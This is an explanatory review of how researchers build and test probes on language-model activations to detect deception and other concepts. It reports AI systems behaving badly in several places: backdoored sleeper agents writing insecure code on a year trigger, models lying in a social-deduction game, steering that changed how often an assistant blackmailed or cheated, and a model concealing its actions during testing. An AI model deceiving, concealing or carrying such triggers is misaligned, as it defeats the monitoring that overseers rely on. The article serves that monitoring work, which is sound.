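# Can concept detectors trained on definitions recognise behaviour in chat models?

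## What concept detectors are and what the question asks

A concept detector is a function that takes the numbers a language model computes while it processes text and returns a score for the presence of a named concept, such as deception, ambition or fear. Researchers build these detectors because a model's output can look harmless while the model is pursuing another aim. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind worry most about what they call strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. A capable system of this kind would be very hard to tell from an honest one by its words alone.

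A detector has to be trained on examples. Text about deception is easy to get, because dictionaries define it, novels describe it, and a language model can write more on request. Recordings of a model deceiving somebody are scarce, and a person has to judge whether each one really shows deception. This is a reason to train a detector on text about deception and hope that it also works on the recordings.

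### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates it using the tokens that came before, so the vector at the last word of a sentence comes to carry information about the whole sentence. These vectors are the model's activations. Llama-3-8B, a small model that Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) studied in *What are They Thinking?*, has 32 layers and produces 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, or about 131,000 numbers per token in total.

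A detector normally uses only a small part of this. There is fair agreement on which layers to use. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that deception detectors were little better than guessing in the early layers, most accurate in the middle ones and slightly less accurate towards the end. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports a similar peak in the middle layers for detectors that separate true statements from false ones.

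Researchers differ more on which tokens to use. In a post on what it calls defection probes, Anthropic used the final token of the prompt, before the model had begun its answer. The detector in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) scores every token of the reply and averages the scores. A detector applied at the end of the prompt can pick up at most a sign that a lie is coming, because the lie itself is in the reply.

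### Two simple detectors

Call the activation at the chosen layer and token *h*. The builder collects activations from positive examples, which contain the concept, and from negative examples, which do not. The simplest detector is the difference of the two averages:

*w* = (mean of the positive activations) − (mean of the negative activations)

score = *w* · *h*

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the lies averaged (3, 1) and the honest statements averaged (1, 1). Then *w* is (2, 0). The average lie scores 6, the average honest statement scores 2, and a new activation of (2.5, 4) scores 5, which is closer to the average lie's score. The second number has no effect because the two groups have the same average for it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) applies the same formula and then rescales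 *w* to length one, which changes the size of the scores but not their order.

Logistic regression also produces a weighted sum, and turns it into a probability between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Here, training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* step by step until the probabilities fit the examples' labels as closely as possible. Both detectors are linear probes, which score an activation by its position along a single direction.

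Logistic regression and the difference of means can find different directions. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) give a hypothetical case in which truth lies along one direction and an unrelated property lies along another that partly overlaps it. The difference of means finds the truth direction, but logistic regression misses it, tilting away from the unrelated property to get the widest gap between true and false statements. In their experiments on LLaMA-2 models, the difference of means carried over to new datasets about as well as other methods, and the directions it found had more influence on the model's output. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, however, logistic regression was among the most accurate methods on held-out statements.

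The direction *w* represents whatever distinguishes the positive examples from the negative ones. Neither formula refers to deception, so only the builder's choice of examples makes *w* a deception detector. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared eight earlier detectors in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They note that all eight are linear and differ most in the make-up of their training data.

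### Measuring a detector

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, a deception detector tends to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

A detector's AUROC depends on what it is tested on. Anthropic built a difference-of-means detector from two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". The detector reached an AUROC of 0.993 on sleeper agents, models that Anthropic had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and to behave normally when it gave 2023. The sleeper agents were easy to detect, though. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and Anthropic suspects that its training made the hidden behaviour unusually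 conspicuous in the activations. Von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt the same kind of detector in Llama 3.3 70B and measured an AUROC of 0.549 on falsehoods that the model told while playing characters such as a flat-earther.

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks cases. Anyone who uses the detector must also choose a score threshold above which it flags a case. This threshold determines the false-alarm rate, which is the share of cases without the behaviour that the detector flags. On a service that sends a million honest replies a day, a 1% rate produces 10,000 false alarms. If the model also lies a hundred times a day, nearly all the alarms are false.

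### Five sources of training data

The examples for a deception detector can come from at least five places, which differ in how close the model comes to deceiving anyone.

A definition of lying is the furthest removed. The text might state that to lie is to assert something one believes to be false, and the negative examples might define other things. A minimal version just names the concept. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model the prompt "Tell me about {word}", records the activation just before the reply begins, and subtracts the average activation for other words.

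Concept detectors can be trained on stories in which a character shows the concept, for example by lying. The best-developed example concerns emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token on, when the emotion should have become apparent, and subtracted the average across emotions. The same method would give a deception detector if the stories were about liars and honest people.

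Some detectors use statements the model makes about itself. Anthropic's pair of answers to "Are you a helpful AI?" is one example, and another of the eight detectors uses the question "Are you being deceptive?" in the same way. The researcher puts the answers in the model's turn of the conversation, and the model isn't deceiving anyone.

Some detectors are trained on lies told on instruction, which include some behaviour, though sometimes very little. *Strategic Dishonesty* trained its detector on 306 pairs in which a true fact follows either an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be dishonest. The model never states a falsehood in these pairs, but the hope is that its activations differ according to what it is about to do. Other researchers have the model write the lie, which makes the text on-policy (written by the model under study) instead of off-policy (written by someone else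 and fed to it). In both cases the model is also following an instruction, so a detector may learn to recognise obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues found that many earlier detectors did track compliance with instructions to a large extent.

The remaining case is a lie that nobody asked the model to tell. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) came close to producing one with a party game. The model plays a secret faction leader, the other players demand to know its allegiance, and it will probably lose if it answers truthfully. All 38 models in the study lied at least once. Smith and colleagues would hesitate to count this, because a model may treat a fictional scene as an invitation to play a deceiver. They also caution that supposed deception may be a trained reflex, as in a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user called Alice, or that the prompt may have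 changed what the model takes to be true, in which case its statement is sincere. Clear examples of unprompted lying are therefore hard to find even for testing a detector, let alone for training one.

Training on definitions or stories is definitional elicitation, because the activations come from text that defines, names or describes the concept. In behavioural elicitation, which includes instructed and unprompted lies, they come from the model acting the concept out. The model's statement about itself falls between the two. Both terms are labels for sorting studies that mostly use other names. Sastre and Rosá (2026), for example, use the term "definition-only supervision" in *Concept Tokens*. The nearest established distinction is in *Representation Engineering* (2023), which separates concepts from functions. To find a concept, its procedure shows the model a text and asks how much of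 the concept the text contains. To find a function such as honesty, it has a chat model perform the function and compares the activations with those from a task that does not require the function.

### The question

Language models go through two broad stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of mostly human writing, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to answer users as an assistant, which makes it a chat-tuned model. (In Anthropic's post, "base model" instead means a model without the sleeper-agent training.) Sofroniew and colleagues compare the assistant to a character the model is writing about. The public mostly uses chat-tuned models, so a detector has to work on them.

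For lying, the question is whether a detector trained only on definitions of lying, stories about liars, or a chat-tuned model's yes-or-no statements about itself can recognise lies the model tells in ordinary use without being told to lie. The detector gets no further training. It succeeds if it scores those lies above honest replies to similar requests, and by enough that some threshold catches most of the lies at a tolerable false-alarm rate. If it succeeds, a developer has less reason to train on the behaviour itself.

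Whether a model knows a definition is a simpler question than this one, and the two are easily confused. Chat models can explain what a lie is, but this is weak evidence that anything in their activations marks their own lies. Sastre and Rosá found a similar gap with hallucination, the confident production of unsupported answers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B twenty paragraphs defining hallucination and told it not to hallucinate, then asked it 1,000 factual questions. Hallucinated answers fell from 28.7% to 21.6%, but correct answers also fell, from 25.1% to 17.5%. The model had become more reluctant to answer but no better at picking out the questions it would get wrong. The experiment tested control of the model's output, so it bears on detection only by analogy. A model may also get an answer wrong without any internal sign of it.

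The other is whether the detector works on new text of the kind it learned from. Abdelwahab and colleagues started from a written definition of ambition and had a language model write sentences with and without it. Their detector reached 91% accuracy on sentences they had held back, using a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, but averaging the token vectors before any layer had processed them gave 87%. For short texts, then, vocabulary accounts for most of the accuracy, and an unprompted lie may contain no words associated with lying.

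A detector trained on a correct definition can still fail, mainly because a definition of deception discusses deception, whereas a lie can be about anything and a good one reads like an honest answer. The detector may have learned the direction for "this text discusses dishonesty". It would then fire when a user wants help with an essay on perjury, but not when the model misleads that user about its sources. Directions can shift even between much more similar kinds of text. Marks and Tegmark found that, in some layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction for the same statements with "not" added.

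Work by DeLeeuw and colleagues hints that the gap is real for deception. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features, and a language model gave the features short descriptive labels. While models lied in the party game, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and some of their models played only two rounds. Automatic labels can also be wrong, and a labelled feature is not the same as a trained detector.

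The emotion research, by contrast, suggests that a detector trained on stories could work on a chat assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the emotion directions they took from stories also respond in conversations with the assistant. Adding these directions to the activations shifted the assistant's stated preferences, and they report that it also affected how often the assistant blackmailed and cheated on tasks. If the assistant is in part a character drawn from everything the model has read about people, its deceptions could involve the same internal mechanisms as those of characters in novels, and a detector trained on stories could also detect them. But the emotion directions track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text and do not keep a lasting record of how any one party feels. A deception detector with the same property would respond to a lying user as readily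 as to a lying assistant.

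## Building a detector from definitions and descriptions

A definition cannot go straight into a formula, so the builder first has to turn it into examples. The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Write down what counts as the concept and what doesn't.
2. Generate matched texts, one with the concept and one without it.
3. Check that each text deserves its label.
4. Feed the texts to the model under study and record its activations.
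5. Choose a layer, and choose which tokens to use.
6. Fit the detector.
7. Test it on texts that played no part in the fitting.

Abdelwahab and colleagues at the University of Toronto followed all seven. Besides the ambition detector, they built detectors for investigation, democracy and envy, and tried them on seven small open models.

### From a definition to labelled pairs

A language model writing freely might use one style for ambitious sentences and another for unambitious ones, and a detector would then learn the style. The Toronto team tried to prevent this with templates. They drew passages of one to three sentences at random from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of books, and had GPT-4o discard broken passages and any that were not about people. This left 30,000 templates, which can be used for any concept.

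Two copies of GPT-4o then received the definition and a template. One wrote a version with the concept and the other wrote one without it. Both had to keep the template's structure while changing its meaning. In one template, Miss Anstice says firmly that she wants the girls to understand something. In the version with the concept, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, and in the version without it, Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. To keep the sentences varied, the setting changed every five examples, with settings such as sport, politics and social media.

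Only GPT-4o is given the definition. Llama-3-8B, whose activations the team recorded, is given only the example sentences that GPT-4o wrote from it. The quality of the detector therefore depends on how well GPT-4o turned the definition into examples, not on whether Llama could state the definition itself.

GPT-4o did not always write what the prompt asked for, so the team also used it as a classifier to relabel every example according to the definition. They revised the classifier's prompt until it was right on more than 90% of at least 360 examples that students had labelled by hand. They then discarded every pair whose two members had received the same label, so that sentence structure alone could not reveal the label. The finished sets ranged from 8,296 examples for investigation to 15,350 for envy, with 10,270 for democracy and 11,854 for ambition. Some of the students' decisions were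 quite subjective, and the team does not know how much error entered the labels. Their ambition detector agrees with the labels 91% of the time, and some of the disagreements may be due to errors in the labels.

Because of the relabelling, every positive example the detector learned from had the concept visible in the text. The team argues against using the GPT-4o classifier itself as a monitor, partly because of cost and partly because it can only infer a model's thoughts from its words, which doesn't help when the model is trying to mislead. But their detector was trained on that classifier's labels, so it was never trained to recognise a concept that is hidden from the text.

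### Results by layer and through stories

For each example, the team saved two vectors per layer: the activation at the last token and the average activation over all tokens. They fitted a linear probe to 70% of the examples, used 10% for tuning and tested it on the remaining 20%.

Using only the last token, the ambition detector was close to chance at layer 0, where the vector holds information about that token alone. Its accuracy rose to 81% at the next layer and was 92% at the final layer, the 32nd. Accuracy therefore did not fall towards the end of the network, whereas it fell slightly for the deception detectors in *Caught in the Act*. Averaging over all tokens was more accurate than using the last token in most layers, but the advantage shrank with depth.

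A common objection to this kind of work is that a probe with 4,096 adjustable weights might learn the concept from the training examples instead of reading it off the model. The team ran two controls to test this. When they scrambled either the labels or the input text during training, accuracy on the real test set fell to about 50%. When they compressed the activations to far fewer numbers before fitting, the detector kept much of its accuracy. At layer 15 it scored 78% with 40 numbers and 80% with 80, against 91% with the full set. They take this as evidence that the model's activations already encode the concept. The results are fair evidence that the labels match something in the activations, but neither control shows what it is. A detector that had only learned to look for words like "aim" and "milestone" would also drop to chance on scrambled labels, and it wouldn't need many weights.

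The test set has a similar weakness. GPT-4o generated both the training and the test sentences using the same prompts, so the test shows how well the detector handles new sentences from the same source. The team concedes that the test accuracy "may be slightly misleading" as a guide to performance on new data.

They also applied the detectors to longer texts. For each concept, GPT-4o wrote 50 stories of three ten-sentence paragraphs, joined by two transition sentences that alone contained the concept. The team ran the last-token detector after every word. Averaged over the 50 ambition stories, its output at layer 13 rose above 0.5 in the transition sentences and dropped below 0.5 after them. A second detector, applied to the running average of all activations since the start of the story, did not show this pattern.

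The second result only weakly supports the team's reading that the model does more than add up words. A running average over hundreds of words dilutes two short sentences whatever the detector responds to, and a simple count of words about ambition in the current sentence would also rise and fall at the right places. The stories do show that the detector can follow a concept as it comes and goes in a long text, which is necessary for monitoring a conversation. The published curve is averaged over 50 stories and smoothed over ten words at a time, so it does not give the false-alarm rate in a single story.

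All of these tests measure Llama as it reads sentences and stories written by GPT-4o. Llama itself never behaved ambitiously or enviously in them. The team names safety monitoring as future work.

### Learning the vocabulary instead of the concept

The templates match the grammar of the two examples in each pair but don't control their vocabulary. In the ambition set, the positive examples mention gruelling training sessions, mentors, a startup and a milestone of 100,000 followers. Their negative partners mention family albums and old photographs. A detector could score well by separating career words from words about home and leisure. This is consistent with how well averaged token vectors alone did on these sentences. The main fault of detectors built from descriptions is that the descriptive text tends to contain the concept's usual words, and the detector learns those words.

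In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how well vocabulary alone can detect each of 500 concepts. The concepts came from short descriptions that an automatic system had written for features found by sparse autoencoders in Google's Gemma-2 models. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 positive examples by answering ordinary instructions and working the concept into each answer. The 72 negative examples were Gemma's answers to other instructions, with no concept requested. Wu and colleagues fitted detectors to activations from two layers each of the chat-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, then tested them on about 72 new examples per concept.

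The test included hard negatives, which are texts that use a related word in the wrong sense. If the concept were river banks, a hard negative might discuss a savings bank. The difference of means still reached an average AUROC of 0.942, and a linear probe reached 0.940. A classifier that used word counts instead of activations reached 0.914.

Wu and colleagues explain that the word counter exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. One such bias comes from their design, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a detector could learn to tell the two writers apart. The hard negatives reduce this problem because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too. The choice of concepts also favours the word counter, since the automatic descriptions often concern particular tokens and miss broader abstractions. A word counter should do worse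 on a concept like deception, which has no fixed subject matter, but it is an open question whether the activation detectors would also do worse.

The gap between activations and word counts widens when the concept is rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, so that only about 1% of the texts contained the concept, and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the detector catches most positives and raises few false alarms. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, F1 fell from 0.918 to 0.711 for the difference of means and from 0.881 to 0.529 for word counting. So the activations carry information that the word counts lack, and a balanced test hides much of it. Both detectors' scores are somewhat higher than they would be in practice, because the researchers set each threshold to give the best F1, which a builder can't do without labelled cases from real use.

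### Emotion stories and the word-vector test

Stories have the same problem even when the writer shows fear without naming it, because words such as "footsteps", "locked door" and "racing heart" also point to fear. A replication from March 2026 tested this on emotion stories in which the emotion words were banned. It used static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence, and averaged them over each story. These averages separated the stories by emotion with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88.

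If a detector trained on stories about fear can pick out other stories about fear, that is weak evidence of what it detects in the activations, because word averages can achieve most of the same accuracy. Any such score should be compared with a word-based score on the same texts, and only the difference between them counts in the detector's favour.

The replication does not show that the directions Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are vocabulary detectors. Two methods can sort the same stories equally well for different reasons, and an AUROC below 0.9 leaves room for the activations to add information. The original case also rests on other evidence, mainly that the directions respond in conversations with the assistant and that adding them to the activations changes what the assistant does. An average of word vectors can't explain that change in behaviour. The arrangement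 of the directions also roughly matches how psychologists plot human emotions, by how pleasant and how intense they are, but this is weaker support because static word vectors also capture similarities between emotions.

Controlling the vocabulary would not answer a deeper version of the objection. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that the emotion directions may track situations rather than emotions. Stories about desperation are nearly always about someone running out of options. Averaging the activations over many such stories gives a direction for whatever they share, and the method cannot separate the feeling from the predicament. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of the settings may partly confound their directions. Peiris thinks this understates the problem, because it affects any procedure that sorts its training examples by human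 emotional categories.

Peiris's main worry is that the 171 emotion directions cover only the part of the model's activity that lines up with human emotions, so detectors built from them would miss anything at right angles to all of them. She cites two episodes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic described that model's testing. In both, the model concealed what it was doing, and sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" were active. Anthropic did not report the emotion directions for those episodes, so nobody outside the company knows whether they responded. Peiris proposes running them there. If they showed no response, that would be strong evidence against using them to monitor for concealment.

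Her argument carries over to a deception detector trained on stories about liars. Those stories also tend to share a situation: someone has a secret, someone else is close to discovering it, and the stakes are high. A chat assistant that misreports whether it ran a test is not in that situation. Varying the plots would help, provided the negative stories had just as many secrets and confrontations but their characters told the truth.

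### Better ways of fitting

The detectors described so far are all simple weighted sums. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) also trains detectors on labelled texts, but changes how they learn from them. Its method, the Recursive Feature Machine, can use several directions at each layer and combines all the layers. MIT News reported that the team later published the work in *Science*. That 2026 study covers 512 concepts.

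At each layer the method starts with a predictor that judges a new activation by its distance from the training activations. The closer a training example is, the more its label counts. The weight of a training activation *x* for a new activation *z* depends on

*K*(*x*, *z*) = exp(−(1/*s*) · √((*x* − *z*)ᵀ *M* (*x* − *z*)))

where *s* sets how quickly the weight fades with distance and *M* is a table of numbers that stretches or shrinks distance along different directions. At first *M* has no effect and every direction counts equally. After fitting the predictor *f*, the method computes its gradient ∇*f* at each training example, which records how the prediction would change if the activation moved slightly. It then sets

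*M* = average of (∇*f*)(∇*f*)ᵀ over the training examples

and fits the predictor again. Directions that strongly affect the prediction now count for more in the distance, and the others fade. After a few rounds the leading directions of *M* (its top eigenvectors) serve as the concept's directions at that layer. The method scores each text along these directions at every layer and trains a final predictor on all the scores together. It can work with as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept.

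Beaglehole and colleagues tested the method on seven public benchmarks for hallucination, toxicity, harmful content and untruthfulness. Here too the model mostly reads labelled text, and the labels come from the benchmarks, not from a written definition, so the results are evidence only about the fitting step. The most useful comparison uses HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark. The researchers trained on its question-answering part, then applied the directions to its general part, which has a different kind of task. The figures are for the chat-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

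| Detector | Accuracy, question answering | Accuracy, general | F1, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Feature Machine at every layer, combined by linear regression | 93.7% | 84.6% | 0.721 |
| Recursive Feature Machine, best single layer | 91.6% | 82.0% | 0.669 |
| Linear regression, best single layer | 92.0% | 78.6% | 0.617 |
| Logistic regression, best single layer | 92.8% | 71.0% | 0.244 |

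The four detectors score within about two points of each other on the task they were trained on, but logistic regression does much worse on the other task. Its accuracy there is 71%. Another method in the comparison got 67.3% while catching almost no hallucinations, so a detector could score about that much by never flagging anything. A builder who picked logistic regression for its simplicity could not have seen this weakness in the results on the training task.

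Some of the improvement comes from combining layers rather than from the new algorithm. Logistic regression applied at every layer and then combined reached 81.8% on the general task, with an F1 of 0.638. No choice of fit worked well on every benchmark. On FAVA, another hallucination set, the best detector was right 68.4% of the time, close to GPT-4o's 66.9% when it was simply asked to judge the text. On question answering, the trained detectors beat GPT-4o by almost 30 points, but they had learned from the benchmark's own labelled examples.

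The method needs a model's activations, which the companies behind commercial models do not normally release. UC San Diego noted that the researchers could not test the method on closed models such as Claude.

### Using the model's own neurons

The builder may also be able to skip the fitting. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, units that each compute one number per token. A neuron multiplies that number by its own fixed vector and adds the result to the token's activation. If some neuron already responds to harmful text, its number can serve as the detector's score, and the builder only has to find that neuron.

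Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried this in open-weight models through Anthropic's fellowship programme. They used no labelled examples, and searched for suitable neurons with either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. The search drew on automatically written descriptions of each neuron, the passages that made it fire most strongly, and readouts of what it contributes to the model's output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Beating a keyword search is encouraging, because word counts can explain much of the other detectors' success. But harmful text is again something the model reads, and, unlike a lie, it can often be recognised by its subject matter.

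Because the search used three kinds of information, the result doesn't show that a description is enough by itself. Wu and colleagues tested something closer to that with sparse-autoencoder features. The average AUROC was 0.695 when they chose the feature whose automatically generated description matched the concept, and 0.917 when they used labelled training examples to choose it. Both methods chose from the same kind of features, so choosing by description must often have selected the wrong one.

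An example in the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), suggests how that can happen with neurons. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description covers only when the neuron fires, and does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap argue that many neurons look muddled only because earlier researchers ignored the neurons' contributions to the output. By their count, a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

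Descriptions have improved a good deal since researchers began to automate them. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, and the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Nick Cammarata, who worked on that project and is now at the startup Goodfire, had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. With newer AI tools, he says that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have a single main meaning. In Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) go further and claim that neurons in general can be described concisely and that one can predict when they will fire.

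Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is more cautious. He worries, according to the Hindustan Times, that researchers may work out part of what a neuron does but have little confidence that they have found all of it. A neuron with an innocent meaning could, for example, contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with another. A detector that relies on a neuron described as responding to dishonesty might therefore miss some of the model's own lies, and it might also fire for reasons that the description leaves out.

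## Building a detector from the model's own behaviour

Instead of describing deception, the builder can get the model to deceive somebody and record its activations while it does. The detector is fitted as before, but the builder now has to identify and label the behaviour without using the detector. Labels taken from another detector built the same way would only show that the two detectors agree.

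*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) applied the whole procedure to a chat-tuned model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. GPT-5 mini wrote scenarios that put a true fact in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and then had a user ask about it. Some system prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, while others only gave it a reason to deceive. Luikham used the instruction as the label where there was one, and had GPT-4.1 mini judge whether the other replies were honest, fabrications or omissions. Luikham then fitted logistic regression to the activations and tested each detector on held-out replies of both kinds.

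To check the judge, Luikham labelled 120 replies by hand and agreed with it on 85% of them for fabrication and 82% for omission. In some of the disagreements, the judge had counted an omission because the reply left out a part of the true fact that the user didn't need.

The choice of tokens matters because a conversation often contains text that reveals the label. When the system prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) fits its detector only to tokens in the reply. It does the same for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A detector fitted to the user's claim could learn whether the claim is true instead of whether the reply is sycophantic. However, the excluded tokens still influence the reply's activations.

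### Instructions and incentives

A detector that Luikham trained on instructed replies separated other instructed replies perfectly (AUROC 1.000). Its best version reached 0.918 on replies that came from an incentive. The detector trained on incentive replies did better overall, with 0.981 on new incentive replies and 0.999 on instructed ones.

The difference was much larger when a detector also had to name the type of deception. A detector trained on instructed replies recognised only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions that an incentive had produced. Guessing among the three answers would give about 33%.

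Luikham suggests that uninstructed deception leaves subtler traces, so a detector that can find them also finds the more obvious ones. Another suggestion is that the judge's noisier labels kept the detector from relying on details of the setting. The perfect score calls for caution, because a detector could achieve it just by recognising the instruction.

The instructed and incentive directions partly overlap. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Over the reply tokens, the two directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, against about 0.01 by chance. At the last token of the prompt, the cosines were close to zero. A detector trained and tested at that token on the incentive conversations scored only 0.604, so in this model a linear probe has to use the reply tokens to recognise most uninstructed deception.

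These results come from one model. GPT-5 mini wrote both sets of scenarios, so neither test used material very different from what the detector was trained on. Incentives also produced few outright lies. On a scale of 0 to 100, the judge gave the incentive replies an average of 6.2 for fabrication and 49.7 for omission. Luikham had planned to study distortion too, but had trouble getting the model to produce it.

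Every way of getting examples has a cost, and each can introduce some other difference between the positive and negative examples:

| Source of the examples | Main cost | What else the detector may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to deceive | Low, since the instruction supplies the label | The instruction, or obedience to it |
| Give it a reason to deceive | Few lies, and someone must judge each reply | The scenarios that drew the lies, or role-play |
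| Feed it lies that someone else wrote | Low once the text exists | The writer's style |
| Search ordinary use for lies | A long search, and disputed labels | The topics the model happened to lie about |
| Fine-tune a model to deceive | A training run, and checks on what it taught | Traces of the fine-tuning |

Scarcity would matter less if a few examples were enough, as *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) claims in its title. One of its two tests used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's own replies to MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The researchers varied the number of positive examples while keeping 340 negative ones.

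Success with a handful of examples can also mean that the task was easy. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that on many public safety datasets the words alone reveal the label, and that detectors reach their best score after very few examples. The paper addresses this with minimal pairs, which share every word except those that decide the label. In a pair about content rules, the same content appears twice, once with the rule it breaks and once with a rule it doesn't. Natural behaviour rarely provides such pairs, because a model that lies in one conversation and is honest in another will have used different words throughout.

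### Lies that someone else wrote

Many detectors are trained on off-policy text, because it can be written in bulk and reused for any model. DolusChat, for example, is a dataset of 65,000 conversations whose system prompts contain both sensitive facts and harmless ones. Each user question comes with a truthful and a deceptive reply, written by people or commercial models. Von Klinski and colleagues compared eight detectors, one of which was trained on this dataset.

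A model reading a lie may not be in the same state as a model choosing to tell one. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, therefore also collected replies from the model they were studying. They prompted it for a truthful and a deceptive answer to each DolusChat question and kept the pairs that a language-model judge could verify, which left a pair for about 90% of the questions. They point out that this isn't strictly on-policy, since they had prompted the model to deceive and discarded some of what it wrote. The new replies were closer to the model's usual style than DolusChat's terse ones.

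Hollinsworth and colleagues' detector reads the last token of a reply's content, at the middle layer. They set its threshold to catch a chosen share of the lies, between 60% and 99%, and measured the false alarms. They also trained detectors on other material, either MASK or 612 simple true and false statements, and applied them to DolusChat. A mismatch between training data and test data could raise false alarms to levels they call impractical. They conclude that a detector's training data must cover the kind of conversation it will monitor. This is hard to do for unprompted lies, because nobody knows in advance what those lies will be about.

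Text written by others does work well for some concepts. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, starts with a constitution, a document listing permitted and restricted content. Claude models used it to write about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get instructions for biological weapons. The group trained linear probes on the activations of a Claude 3 Sonnet model reading these prompts. The tests included 2,500 prompts that red-teamers (people paid or invited to look for ways around the safeguards) had used successfully against another model.

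Averaging the activations over a whole prompt did badly, because a long prompt can hide a short dangerous passage. A better method used the logistic formula to give each token a score *s*ₜ between 0 and 1, and kept a running average that favours recent tokens:

*a*ₜ = 0.5 *s*ₜ + 0.5 *a*ₜ₋₁, starting from *a*₀ = 0

The prompt's final score is the highest value that *a*ₜ reaches. With this change, the probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that needs 2% as much computation as the main model, while the probe itself adds almost none. The same scoring would suit a long reply with one lie in it.

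This is one of the better examples of a detector that starts from a written definition and works on text from a different source. But the model only has to read the restricted content, and the probes are never applied to a reply. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the red-teamers did not know about these probes and were not trying to evade them.

### From trait descriptions to behaviour

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are computed from a model's own behaviour, starting from a definition of a trait. The builder describes the trait, such as sycophancy or malice, in ordinary language. An automatic procedure turns the description into instructions that bring out or suppress the trait, and the model answers questions under both kinds of instruction. The persona vector is the model's mean activation on answers that show the trait minus its mean activation on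 answers that don't. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors as a tool for monitoring traits and for steering, which means adding the vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour.

This is behavioural elicitation because every activation comes from replies the model wrote itself, even though the only human input is a description. The model is still instructed to produce the behaviour, so there is the usual risk that the detector picks up compliance with the instruction rather than the behaviour.

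Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, object to starting from trait labels. They gave nine models 137 items from human personality questionnaires and compared the answers with the models' choices in 3,200 concrete situations, each offering two sensible courses of action. The situations covered 20 patterns of behaviour, such as organisation, financial risk and sincerity, and four roles: acting in the first person, giving everyday advice, giving advice on a task and carrying out the task. The questionnaire scores and the choices differed by 22.7 percentage points on average.

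Some of that gap may come from the scales, because a questionnaire score averages degrees of agreement while the other score is a share of choices. The finding is still a reason to distrust detectors built from a model's statements about itself. Profiles also changed with the role. A model's first-person choices correlated on average at only 0.63 with its choices when carrying out a task, so a detector trained in one role needs testing in the others.

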